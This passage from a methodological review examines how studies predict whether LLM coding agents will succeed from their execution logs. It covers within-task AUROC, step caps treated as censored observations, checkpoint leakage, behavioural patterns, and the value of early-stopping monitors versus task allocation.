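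Silva and colleagues had found a stronger signal in the same collections, but for a different outcome, whether the code at a given moment passed its tests. Their probes estimated this with an AUROC of up to 0.83 and could predict the results of later edits up to about 25 steps ahead. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which shows that the original probes found a real pattern, but the pattern could still be that some bugs are easier to fix than others.

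### Later signals and stronger models

Prediction improves as a run goes on and works less well for stronger models, which helps to explain why within-task scores differ so much between collections.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the SWE-agent analysis with only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The loss of short runs from later comparisons therefore does not fully explain the improvement over time. The improvement makes sense because attempts at the same task start from the same information and diverge as the agent makes mistakes and sees the results.

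*Last Step Matters* (2026) offers less direct evidence for this pattern. It reports that a model's stated confidence at the final step predicted the outcome with an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while early signs of uncertainty were poor predictors. Each combination pools different tasks, so some of the 0.85 may come from models stating lower confidence by the end of harder tasks.

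Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC tended to fall as model capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66 across the 17 models on LiveClawBench. The weakest model's failures were the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.832, while the AUROCs for the two strongest models were 0.444 and 0.490. In the SWE-agent runs, the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) and 0.569 for the largest (405 billion).

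The scores for individual LiveClawBench models are very imprecise. The 500 mixed combinations of model and task come to about 29 per model, and each typically has three attempts and therefore two pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score about 0.075 above or below 0.5. The strongest models' scores are therefore compatible with guessing and give no reason to think that these models' successful runs look worse than their failures. The weakest model's score is too high for chance to be a likely explanation.

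One possible reason for the pattern is that weak models fail in more obvious ways. For example, a program can easily count the 28 syntax errors in GPT-4's failed attempt at the Django rounding bug. A stronger model may instead write a clean patch that misses one condition in the bug report, and its log may look much like a successful attempt's.

However, task difficulty also confounds the comparison between models. The comparison includes only tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and these differ from model to model. A weak model has mixed results on fairly easy tasks and a strong one on harder tasks, where any model's failures may be harder to detect. Comparing the models only on tasks where all of them had mixed results would help separate the two explanations.

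### What can a score near 0.5 hide?

Within-task AUROC says nothing about tasks that an agent always solved or always failed, which are the majority in every collection. Whether a task counts as mixed also depends on the number of attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability q and makes r independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

A task with a 90% success rate has a 27% chance of producing both a success and a failure in three attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. More attempts would bring more tasks into the analysis, especially those where failure is rare.

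Small effects can also go undetected. For the hidden-state probes on the Laguna-XS.2 runs, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.054 here. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a true AUROC of 0.554 or more, but a value such as 0.53 remains possible, so they describe the early signal as weak, not absent.

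Finally, an average can hide a few tasks where failures are easy to predict. The best evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem without tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examines claims that probes can use the first few words of a model's reasoning to predict whether it will solve a maths problem.

Bulut first measured how well a run-blind predictor would do on 192,315 solutions that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 problems. The predictor used only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for 92% of the problems there was just one other attempt. Its pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes had reported.

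Bulut then reconstructed one of those probes using a smaller model's solutions to 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496. Its within-problem score was indistinguishable from guessing at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution. The original study had only one attempt per problem, so w was zero and its data could not have shown the difference.

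The pooled score also dropped to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states right after the question still mostly describe the question, including its difficulty, and that this information fades as the model starts to write. Agents may differ because the results of their actions keep giving them new information about the task.

When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three problems stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. Failures were rare on all three. These problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affected the average. On two of them, failed attempts were much shorter than successful ones, with medians of 2,364 versus 15,321 characters on one problem and 1,299 versus 5,168 on the other. The model had sometimes answered almost immediately instead of working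 through the problem. A rule that flagged long attempts would have flagged mostly successes on these two problems.

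## How do stopping rules and the time of measurement distort the comparison?

Comparing one agent's attempts at the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, but not the effect of the rule that ends each run. Suppose a coding agent stops as soon as it has a working fix and otherwise continues until it reaches a fixed limit. Every failed run is then as long as the limit and nearly every successful run is shorter, so final length separates the two groups almost perfectly, however good the agent is. Final length also can't give early warning of failure, because a failed run reaches its full length only when the limit stops it.

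### Caps, early submission and giving up

Bouzenia and Pradel explain that RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or something ends the run early, with a cap of 40 iterations. Its successful runs averaged 22 iterations and its failed runs averaged 40, so practically all the failed runs must have hit the cap. The average of 40 therefore mostly reflects where the developers put the cap. Bouzenia and Pradel take the longer failures as a sign of higher effort on difficult tasks, and those tasks may well have been harder.

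OpenHands had a cap of 100 iterations in the same study, and only some of its failed runs reached it. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, the longest OpenHands runs had 295 to 297 steps on both benchmarks, among successes as well as failures. This fits a cap of 100 iterations because the paper counts each thought, action and result as a separate step. Some runs apparently succeeded after using their whole budget, which can happen if the code already contains a correct fix when the cap ends the run.

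AutoCodeRover submits its patch without testing it, so whether the patch works does not affect when the run ends. This helps explain why its successful and failed runs were about equally long.

Other stopping rules make failed runs shorter. The function-calling benchmark BFCL ends a round the first time the model does anything other than call a tool, so a model that stops to explain itself too early loses the rest of the round. Fan and colleagues say this is why failed runs were shorter on BFCL. Runs are also shorter when an agent gives up, which can distort other statistics too. Qwen3-4B, the least successful of their five models, still had a fairly high share of correct steps because it often quit before it could make further mistakes. For the same reason, *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, warns that a low average step count does not show that an agent is efficient.

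### The same runs under two caps

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes ten attempts to fix the same bug. Given enough steps, six would succeed, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 steps, and the other four never would. The table shows what an analyst would see under caps of 50 and 100 steps, depending on what the four that would never succeed do.

| The four hopeless attempts | Cap | Success rate | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures | Difference |
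|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the cap | 50 | 40% | 25 | 50 | +25 |
| Continue to the cap | 100 | 60% | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Give up after 10 steps | 50 | 40% | 25 | 23.3 | −1.7 |
| Give up after 10 steps | 100 | 60% | 40 | 10 | −30 |

The lower cap turns the attempts that needed 60 and 80 steps into 50-step failures. Raising the cap makes them successes again, which increases the average length of successes and changes the average length of failures. If the hopeless attempts continue, the difference between the two averages more than doubles. If they give up, the difference goes from almost zero to large and reverses direction. The agent behaves identically in its first 50 steps under both caps.

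The same cap can also affect two agents differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran two models in the same harness on the same 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 100 steps. Qwen3.6-27B solved 68% of its runs and hit the cap in 8%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 34% and hit the cap in 48%, with a median length of 99 steps. If all the capped runs failed, they made up a quarter of the stronger model's failures and nearly three quarters of the weaker model's. The cap therefore shortens the weaker model's failed runs much more, on average, and comparing the two models by the difference in length between their failed and successful runs would partly measure the effect of the cap.

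A cap also makes length a cause of failure, since a run that would succeed in 110 steps fails under a 100-step cap. Shen and colleagues estimated an agent's chance of success at many points in failed runs by restoring the state at each point and letting the agent continue repeatedly. Normally each continuation had only the steps that remained of the original 100. For ten runs per model, they repeated the measurement and gave each continuation a fresh budget of 100 steps. With the fresh budget, the sharpest fall in the chance of success came later in all ten of the weaker model's runs and in some of the stronger model's. Part of the decline that seemed due to the agent's mistakes was therefore due to the budget running out.

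### Capped runs as censored observations

Statisticians call a capped run right-censored. If an agent has found no fix when a 50-step cap ends its run, the analyst knows that 50 steps were not enough, but not how many more the agent needed or whether any number would have worked. Recording the length as 50 treats a minimum as the actual number of steps needed. Dropping such runs is no better, because it removes mostly long runs.

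Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write this as

Z = min(T*, C)

where T* is the step at which the outcome would be settled, C is the cap and Z is the length in the log, which also shows which of the two came first. Their method assumes that, for a given task, C is unrelated to T*. A fixed cap meets this condition. A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not.

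In Raghu and colleagues' data from the simulated shop WebShop, the step cap stopped 145 of 308 runs (47%) before the outcome was known. These runs averaged 30.0 steps, against 9.88 for completed runs. Their tasks may have been harder, as the researchers suggest, but a cap makes unfinished runs longer than finished ones whatever the difficulty. The researchers had already excluded 192 of the original 500 runs (38%) because they ended when the agent produced malformed output. Malformed output is probably related to failure, so they were right not to treat these runs as ordinary censoring, but excluding them leaves out one way in which the agent fails.

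Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses censored runs for as long as they were observed. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i/n_i), over all event times t_i ≤ t

Here d_i is the number of runs in which the event happens at time t_i, n_i is the number still under observation just before t_i, and S(t) is the estimated share of runs without the event by time t. *Too much information* (2022) applies this estimate to programs that solve logic problems. The experimenters had to stop some of these programs before they finished.

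Suppose that half of the ten attempts above had a cap of 50 steps and half a cap of 100, and that the hopeless attempts continue to the cap. The lower cap cuts off the attempt that needed 60 steps and two of the hopeless ones, so the analyst sees five successes in ten runs, or 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs still without a fix. After the four early fixes, this share is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.6. Three runs remain after step 50, and one of them finds a fix at step 80, so the share falls to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The estimated success rate within 80 steps is therefore 60%, which is the true figure. The match is exact only because one in three of the remaining runs succeeds, the same proportion as among the six that were unfinished at step 50.

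An attempt that gives up must not be entered as censored. The estimator assumes that a censored run had the same prospects as the runs that continued, but an agent that has given up will not find a fix later. If the four hopeless attempts give up after 10 steps and the analyst censors them there, every remaining run finds a fix and the estimated success rate is 100%. The analyst should instead count giving up as a failure and report the share of all runs that succeeded within each number of steps. Shen and colleagues define this quantity as

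R(x, b) = P(success and T ≤ b)

for task x, run length T and a budget of b steps. In the example it is 40% at 50 steps under either cap, whatever the hopeless attempts do. *EMPIRIC* reports the same kind of curve for its robots.

Some agent studies already use survival analysis, though for a different event. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They estimated Kaplan–Meier curves from 84,540 runs and censored those that waited until the end. They also modelled the hazard h(t), the chance that an agent takes the reward at step t if it has waited until then:

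log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + Xβ

The term α_t allows the risk to change from step to step, and X contains the model and the experimental conditions. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses the same approach. Neither study shows whether long runs fail more often, because taking the reward is not the same as failing a coding task. An analyst could use the same statistical model to estimate the chance of finding a fix at each step, with the task and the agent in X and giving up treated as a separate event.

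### Why "25% of the way through" reveals the ending

Researchers testing an early warning often measure each run when it is a quarter or half complete. This can't be done during a live run, because its final length isn't known yet. It also gives the predictor information about that length. A quarter of a 20-turn run is 5 turns, and a quarter of an 80-turn run is 20, so the number of turns the predictor receives indicates how long the run will last. This helps it predict failure, because longer runs fail more often in pooled data.

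Cho and colleagues used such checkpoints for their activity-based monitor, Automata. On SWE-agent runs, a simple version with two rules raised its alarms an average of 32% of the way through and had an F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence for an early signal in these runs is therefore an AUROC of 0.66 at the 25% checkpoint, about the same as they got from the length of the complete run alone (0.659).

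Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested for this leak with their reconstruction of Automata:

| What the predictor receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The first 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to the above | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Only the final length | 0.614 |

Replacing the percentage with a fixed number of turns removes about half of the predictor's advantage over guessing. These figures appear to pool tasks, so the remaining half may come largely from task difficulty.

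Percentages cause a leak when they determine how much of the run the predictor receives. They are harmless in a description written after the run has ended, such as Bouzenia and Pradel's account of what agents do in the first and last fifth of a run. Reporting that an alarm came 32% of the way through is also fine if the alarm rule used only the steps up to that point.

### Which runs are left at turn 20?

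Measuring at a fixed turn avoids the leak but excludes runs that end earlier. Fewer than half of the 80,036 SWE-agent runs reached turn 20, and the number of model–task combinations with both a success and a failure fell from 926 to 620. Runs that were solved or abandoned quickly are no longer in the sample at turn 20, so a change in the score may come from the change in which runs are included.

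The same effect can make risk seem to change over time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the hazard at a given step is an average over the runs that have survived until then. Suppose half of all runs have a 20% chance of breaking down at each step and the other half have a 2% chance. The average risk is 11% at the first step. By the eleventh, most of the high-risk runs have broken down, so the average risk among the survivors is about 4%, even though each run's own risk is unchanged.

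The remedy is to follow the same runs at every checkpoint. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with the 63,657 runs that reached turn ten, and confirmed that prediction within tasks improved over the first ten turns. Their result does not show how well a monitor would work at turn one, because an operator cannot know then which runs will reach turn ten. Testing the further improvement between turns ten and 20, when another 28,103 runs dropped out, would require following only the runs that reached turn 20.

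### What a study has to report

Readers need to know how the runs ended to interpret a difference in length. A study should report how many runs the agent submitted, how many it abandoned, and how many were stopped by a cap or an error, with separate counts for successes and failures. It should also give the size and unit of every cap. Readers can tell that RepairAgent's average of 40 was a limit and not a typical length only because Bouzenia and Pradel reported the cap.

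A single truncation rate can miss many runs that were cut off by a limit. *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of training coding agents, sets both a token budget and a limit of 100 interactions. Its truncation figure counts only runs that reached the token budget, and the paper makes clear that this does not cover every reason a run ended.

The study should then report whether it counted capped runs as failures, graded them on the work they left behind or excluded them, and whether the result changes without them. Shen and colleagues repeated their main analyses without the failed runs that had hit the cap and found similar results for the stronger model. If agents had different caps, their average run lengths are not comparable, but their success rates within b steps are comparable for any b up to the smallest cap, provided that a step means the same thing for each agent.

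A study that predicts success during a run should set its checkpoints at numbers of turns or tokens that the operator can observe at the time. It should report how many successful and failed runs reached each checkpoint, and give scores both for a fixed cohort of runs and for all runs still going.

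## Does the way a run is organised predict success better than its length?

The successful and failed attempts at the Django rounding bug took almost the same number of steps, but one agent studied the code and made a single edit while the other edited it repeatedly. Such cases suggest that the order and type of an agent's actions predict success better than their number.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared how their 19 agents organised their runs. They labelled each step by both the action and its result, so a clean edit and an edit that caused a syntax error got different labels. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of +0.68. Success rates tended to be lower for agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing (a correlation of −0.78) and higher for those that spent a larger share of all their steps on validation, such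 as running tests (+0.50).

They illustrate the pattern with a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, on which two agents each took 32 steps. One, which used the model Kimi K2, explored the code first, tried several patches that failed and finally got a test to pass. The other, which used GPT-4, edited at the first step and spent the rest of the run patching and hitting errors. However, the agent that failed on the Django bug also used GPT-4, and in both pairs the better-organised run came from a newer and more capable model.

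### Better habits or better models?

Habits and success rates both belong to the agent in this analysis, so each correlation rests on only 19 data points. Model capability could produce all of them, just as task difficulty can make long runs and failures coincide:

later first edit ← model capability → success

A capable model may read more before it edits and also write better patches, even if the extra reading does nothing for the patches.

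Mehtiyev and Assunção's other results make this plausible. Within SWE-agent, changing the model changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points, while running Claude 4 Sonnet in three different harnesses changed it by at most 10.2. The model seems to determine much of the behaviour too. SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long and OpenHands' are 5,602, yet with the same model, the two had almost the same number of validation actions per run (18.2 and 20.0).

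They also found that agents barely adapt their habits to the task. Whether the bug needed a small or large patch, Claude 3 Opus made its first edit immediately, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5. Some of this stability may come from the measure. If it covers only the first ten steps, these two agents are at opposite ends of the scale and have little room to vary. The share of steps spent on validation can vary more, but it was also stable, at 35–37% for strong agents and 12–19% for weak ones.

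Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent edits too early. But if an agent opens every run the same way, the monitor will flag all of its runs or none. It would have flagged every Claude 3 Opus run, including those for the 15.1% of tasks that the agent solved.

The validation result is also fragile. With 19 agents, a measured rank correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.8. One of the best agents, Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 78.5% of the tasks, though only 0.1% of its steps were validation.

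### The same agent on different tasks

Comparing an agent's successful runs with its own failures removes differences in capability. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 126 agents and 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, holding the model and harness fixed but letting the task vary. For each feature, they counted the agents that succeeded more often at lower values and those that succeeded more often at higher values. The table covers the 119 agents with enough successes and failures, and its last column converts their average effect size into an AUROC.

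| Feature of the run | Agents that do better with less | Agents that do better with more | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 | 0.66 |
| Returns to earlier action patterns | 113 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Variety of action patterns (entropy) | 106 | 9 | 0.61 |
| Share of actions spent testing | 29 | 55 | 0.52 |
| Share spent editing | 60 | 42 | 0.51 |
| Share spent exploring | 61 | 44 | 0.51 |
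| Share of turns with errors | 47 | 48 | 0.50 |

Length predicted failure better and more consistently than any feature describing the kind of work the agent did. Two measures of organisation came close, but they may partly reflect length, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to repeat patterns and add new ones. Ma and colleagues treat these measures and length as one underlying quantity, the complexity of the run.

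Much of length's advantage as a predictor may come from task difficulty, which this comparison does not control for. An average near 0.5 can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. For the share of a run spent exploring, Ma and colleagues estimate that sampling noise does not explain 89% of the variation between agents. Exploration may therefore help predict success for a particular agent, but a rule learned from one agent could be backwards for another. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reversals could be due to differences in which tasks each agent solves.

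*What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* (Thakur, 2026) came closer to testing the advice to read before editing. The full collection has 48,580 runs by 134 agents, but the analysis of behaviour mainly uses older SWE-agent runs. Agents that searched the code before their first edit succeeded more often with all three models, with success rates of 25% against 12% for GPT-4, 40% against 28% for Claude 3.5 and 31% against 18% for GPT-4o. When Thakur compared runs by the same model on tasks of similar difficulty, the gap shrank to between one and three percentage points, and searching first was sometimes associated with less success. Most of the apparent benefit of searching first came from differences between the tasks on which agents did it and those on which they didn't.

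Thakur also found that successful and failed runs differed more in whether errors became more or less frequent during the run than in the total number of errors. The difference in total errors was only 0.14 standard deviations, while the difference in trend was 0.43, even after controlling for length. This comparison held the harness fixed and pooled models and tasks, and the signal was weak or inconsistent in OpenHands.

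Error rates in successful and failed runs were similar until the final third, when they fell sharply in the successful runs. This drop may have little to do with how a run is organised. An agent that stops once its tests pass will nearly always finish with few errors, so the stopping rule alone could produce much of the difference.

### The same agent on the same task

Repeated attempts let an analyst hold both the agent and the task fixed. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work with applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee compared successful and failed attempts within each of 488 model-task pairs that had both.

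For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's adherence is the overlap between its own tools and this usual set:

adherence = number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

Suppose the usual tools are a search tool, a file reader, a spreadsheet and email. If a run uses the first three and a calendar, the two sets have three tools in common out of five different tools overall, so the run's adherence is 0.6.

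Successful runs had higher adherence by 0.060 on average, and by 0.053 after Lee removed the effect of length. Neither task difficulty nor model capability can explain this gap. The gap is modest, though, as successful runs had higher adherence in only 59.8% of the combinations. Adherence ignores the order of actions, so the gap is evidence only about the kind of action. Measures that took order into account gave weaker results.

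Lee goes further and argues that departing from the usual tools causes failure, since only the model's random sampling differs between attempts. But sampling affects everything in a run, including more than the choice of tools. If an agent happens to misread a spreadsheet, the misreading may lead it both to try unusual tools and to give a wrong answer. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor like this could explain the link between unusual tools and failure.

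Adherence did not differ reliably between successes and failures through the first half of the run. The gap was only 0.015 at the three-quarter point and 0.039 by the end on this measure. This timing is consistent with lower adherence being a result of failure. A failing agent may have turned to other tools because the run was already going wrong, or stopped before reaching a tool that the task required. If the task is to email a report, for example, an agent that stops before sending it will not have used the email tool.

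### Orderly failures and disorderly successes

A well-organised run can still fail if the agent finds the right code but writes a wrong patch. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 coding runs with the developers' own patches. Its method, TrajEval, checks whether the agent opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them. For the five more capable models in SWE-agent and OpenHands, 60–69% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified had edited at least half of the right functions.

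Kim and colleagues then examined 914 such failures from SWE-agent. In 29.1%, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived into the final patch. This was more common in longer runs, as expected, because they have more room for repeated edits. In another 10.6%, the agent had written something close to the correct patch and later damaged it. This was unrelated to run length (rank correlation 0.001), so it would not be detectable from a step count.

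The results are broken down by model and harness, but the tasks varied, and the breakdowns cover only failures. Testing whether repeated rewriting predicts failure would also require knowing how often it occurs in successful runs.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) merged several successful runs of each task into a map of known solutions. They then scored other runs by how closely they followed the map and how steadily they moved from exploring to editing to testing. Among 1,136 successful OpenHands runs on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) scored below a cutoff, and the researchers call these "lucky passes".

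"Lucky" is a doubtful description for many of the 122 runs. By the paper's classification, 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual route. Another 41 passed the tests with incomplete fixes, so their outcome labels may be wrong. The remaining 66, or 5.8% of the successes, reached a patch through repeated trial and error, through excessive exploration or without any checking. These counts also depend on the score cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues chose it to separate successes from failures on one version of the score, then applied it to another.

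Some poorly organised runs still succeed, and 54.9% of failed runs scored above the cutoff for staying fairly close to known solutions. Pooled over eight models and 47 tasks, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.766.

### What happens when agents change their habits?

An experiment tests advice more directly than these comparisons do. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. They paired each new run with the same model's original run on the same task, 2,000 pairs in all. The agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant.

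This is good evidence against a large benefit from telling these agents to write more tests, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues estimate that their experiment on 500 tasks had only about a 50% chance of detecting a gain of three points. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment does not show that validation as a whole is useless.

The quality of the tests may matter more than their presence. In *ExecCritic* (2026), feedback from generated tests raised GPT-5.6's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. For a much smaller Qwen model, feedback from its own tests lowered the rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, while feedback from GPT-5.6's tests raised it to 65.3%. So validation can improve results, but its correlation with success may also partly reflect capability, because stronger models write better tests.

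Kim and colleagues tried a different intervention. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers' patch changed, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. This raised its success rate on the same 500 tasks by 4.6 points. The messages gave the agent information it would not normally have, so the gain cannot be credited to better organisation alone.

### When can anyone measure the effect of one step?

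To say that a particular edit caused a failure, one has to know what would have happened without it. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of taking action a′ instead of a at step t as

effect = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | history before step t]

Y(a) is the outcome if the agent takes action a, and E is the average over all the ways the run could continue. The history stays fixed, so both actions start from the same situation.

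Ordinary runs can reveal this effect if three conditions hold. The log must contain everything the model saw, which excludes runs where compaction removed part of the history. Repeating an action must give the same result. The randomness in the model's choice must be unrelated to any hidden factor that affects the outcome. The choice at step t then works like a small randomised experiment, because chance alone determines which action the agent takes from that point.

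The agent must also sometimes choose each of the actions being compared. If it always runs the same search at step t, its runs contain no information about the alternative, so a researcher has to insert the other action, execute it and let the agent continue from the real result.

He and colleagues applied this to a simplified task in which the agent only has to find the files that need changing. They had the agent continue eight times from each of 190 points in runs on 38 tasks. Of the estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

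They attribute this to uncertainty being a property of the task, not of individual steps. Which task the agent was working on explained 64% of the remaining variation in how much the continuations differed, while the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost nothing. But eight continuations is also a very small sample. If continuations succeed half the time, comparing eight from one action with eight from another gives a standard error of 25 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% probability would take about 390 continuations of each action. He and colleagues measured the share of correct files found, so the exact numbers differ for their task, but they could easily have missed moderate effects.

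Asking a language model to read the log and name the decisive step takes much less computation, but it measures something different. For 70 runs, He and colleagues had an evaluator do this with and without access to the steps after the one being judged. When the evaluator could see the later steps, it picked a later step as decisive in 59 of the 70 runs, by an average of 54% of the run's length.

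The effect of later steps is easier to establish when the agent reaches a correct solution partway through a run. In five of the 914 failures that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent wrote exactly the developers' patch and then overwrote it. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the earlier versions and all five passed, so the later edits had turned these successes into failures.

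## What decisions can execution statistics support?

Developers often present a single failure predictor as useful for two decisions. The first is how to allocate computation, that is, which tasks to attempt, how many times and with which model. This decision requires knowledge of the tasks and models. The second is whether to stop a run in progress, which requires knowledge of that run.

Suppose attempts at a task succeed with probability q and cost c tokens on average, so running every attempt to the end yields q/c successes per token. A monitor then stops some runs. It avoids a fraction g of the token cost but also stops a fraction f of the runs that would have succeeded. The yield becomes

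q(1 − f) / [c(1 − g)]

Stopping runs early is an improvement only if the share of tokens saved is larger than the share of successes lost. A monitor that stops half the runs at random loses half the successes but saves less than half the tokens, because every stopped run has already used some. On any single task, a monitor that has no information about the run therefore does more harm than good.

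### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two decisions by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A policy chooses a task, and the program draws one of the agent's recorded runs of that task at random, deducts its tokens from the budget and looks up its outcome. The policy cannot choose a task again after solving it. The score is the number of tasks solved before the budget runs out.

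Their main allocation policy, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each task's success rate. It draws a value from each distribution, divides it by the task's average token use and attempts the task with the highest result. The distributions start from another model's results. If that model solved a task in s of n attempts, the starting distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). Nine successes in ten attempts, for example, give a mean of 10/12, or 0.83. New attempts at the task then update its distribution.

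With 2 million tokens and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Thompson sampling solved 162.0 tasks on average. Round-robin, which attempts every task in turn, solved 53.0, and an oracle that knew the model's true success rates solved 172.9. A fixed ranking based on another model's results solved 166.6, slightly more than Thompson sampling.

Some of this advantage comes from knowing how many tokens each task takes. The allocation policies used the average token count of all the model's recorded runs of a task, which an operator would not have for a new task, while round-robin ignored token counts. Allocation used about 12,000 tokens per solved task and round-robin about 38,000. On the SWE-rebench runs, a policy that had these averages but no initial information about success rates solved 52.5 tasks, compared with 46.1 when it started from another agent's results. Average token use can therefore help allocation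 just by identifying tasks that take few tokens. The score also counts all tasks equally, which doesn't suit a company that needs one particular bug fixed.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping on 250 tasks with the model Laguna-XS.2, using their reconstruction of the Automata monitor to judge each run after five turns. Early stopping without allocation solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget. Because allocation uses knowledge of tasks and early stopping uses knowledge of runs, this comparison provides little evidence about whether the monitor is worth adding. Better evidence is that early stopping did no better than plain round-robin, and that allocation solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, a difference within the range of chance.

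In simulations with monitors of varying accuracy, stopping runs early improved on allocation alone only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget goes mostly to tasks the agent nearly always solves, leaving few failing runs to stop.

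These thresholds apply when the operator decides after five turns whether to abandon a run. The replay did not test later alarms, and recorded runs cannot show how an agent would respond to a hint or use code saved from a stopped attempt.

### Is it better to restart?

Srinivasan and colleagues used a similar replay to test restarting. After 20,000 tokens, their policy replaced the half of the runs with the lowest predicted chance of success. Each original run and its replacement shared a budget of 75,000 tokens. The table compares this policy with restarting the same number of runs at random and with letting every run continue.

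| Harness and model | Continue | Restart low-scoring runs | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing a run solved the most tasks in all four cases. In 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold, it had a higher success rate and a lower average cost than either kind of restart.

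For SWE-agent, the predictor beat random restarts by 1.98 percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about 1.75 points of this to how often the policy restarted runs of each task, and the rest to which runs of the same task it restarted. The predictor rarely restarted runs of easy tasks, so it interrupted fewer successes. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that it could recognise which runs of a task would fail.

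Their accounting probably overstates how much of the token budget a restart wastes, because it counts each token in the log once. An agent rereads its history at every step, so early steps process less input than later ones. If every step adds the same amount of text, the steps that produce the first 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token log account for only about 7% of the total input. Restarting would still bring no gain if the predictor could not distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task.

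The right response also depends on why a run is failing. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) recommends stopping or asking a person if the task is too hard, switching models if the model is too weak, and retrying only if the problem is specific to that attempt. In the earlier example of 100 attempts each at an easy and a hard task, 90% of the failures were on the hard task, where a retry would rarely work. An alarm that detects hard tasks will mostly flag those failures and miss the ones that a retry would fix.

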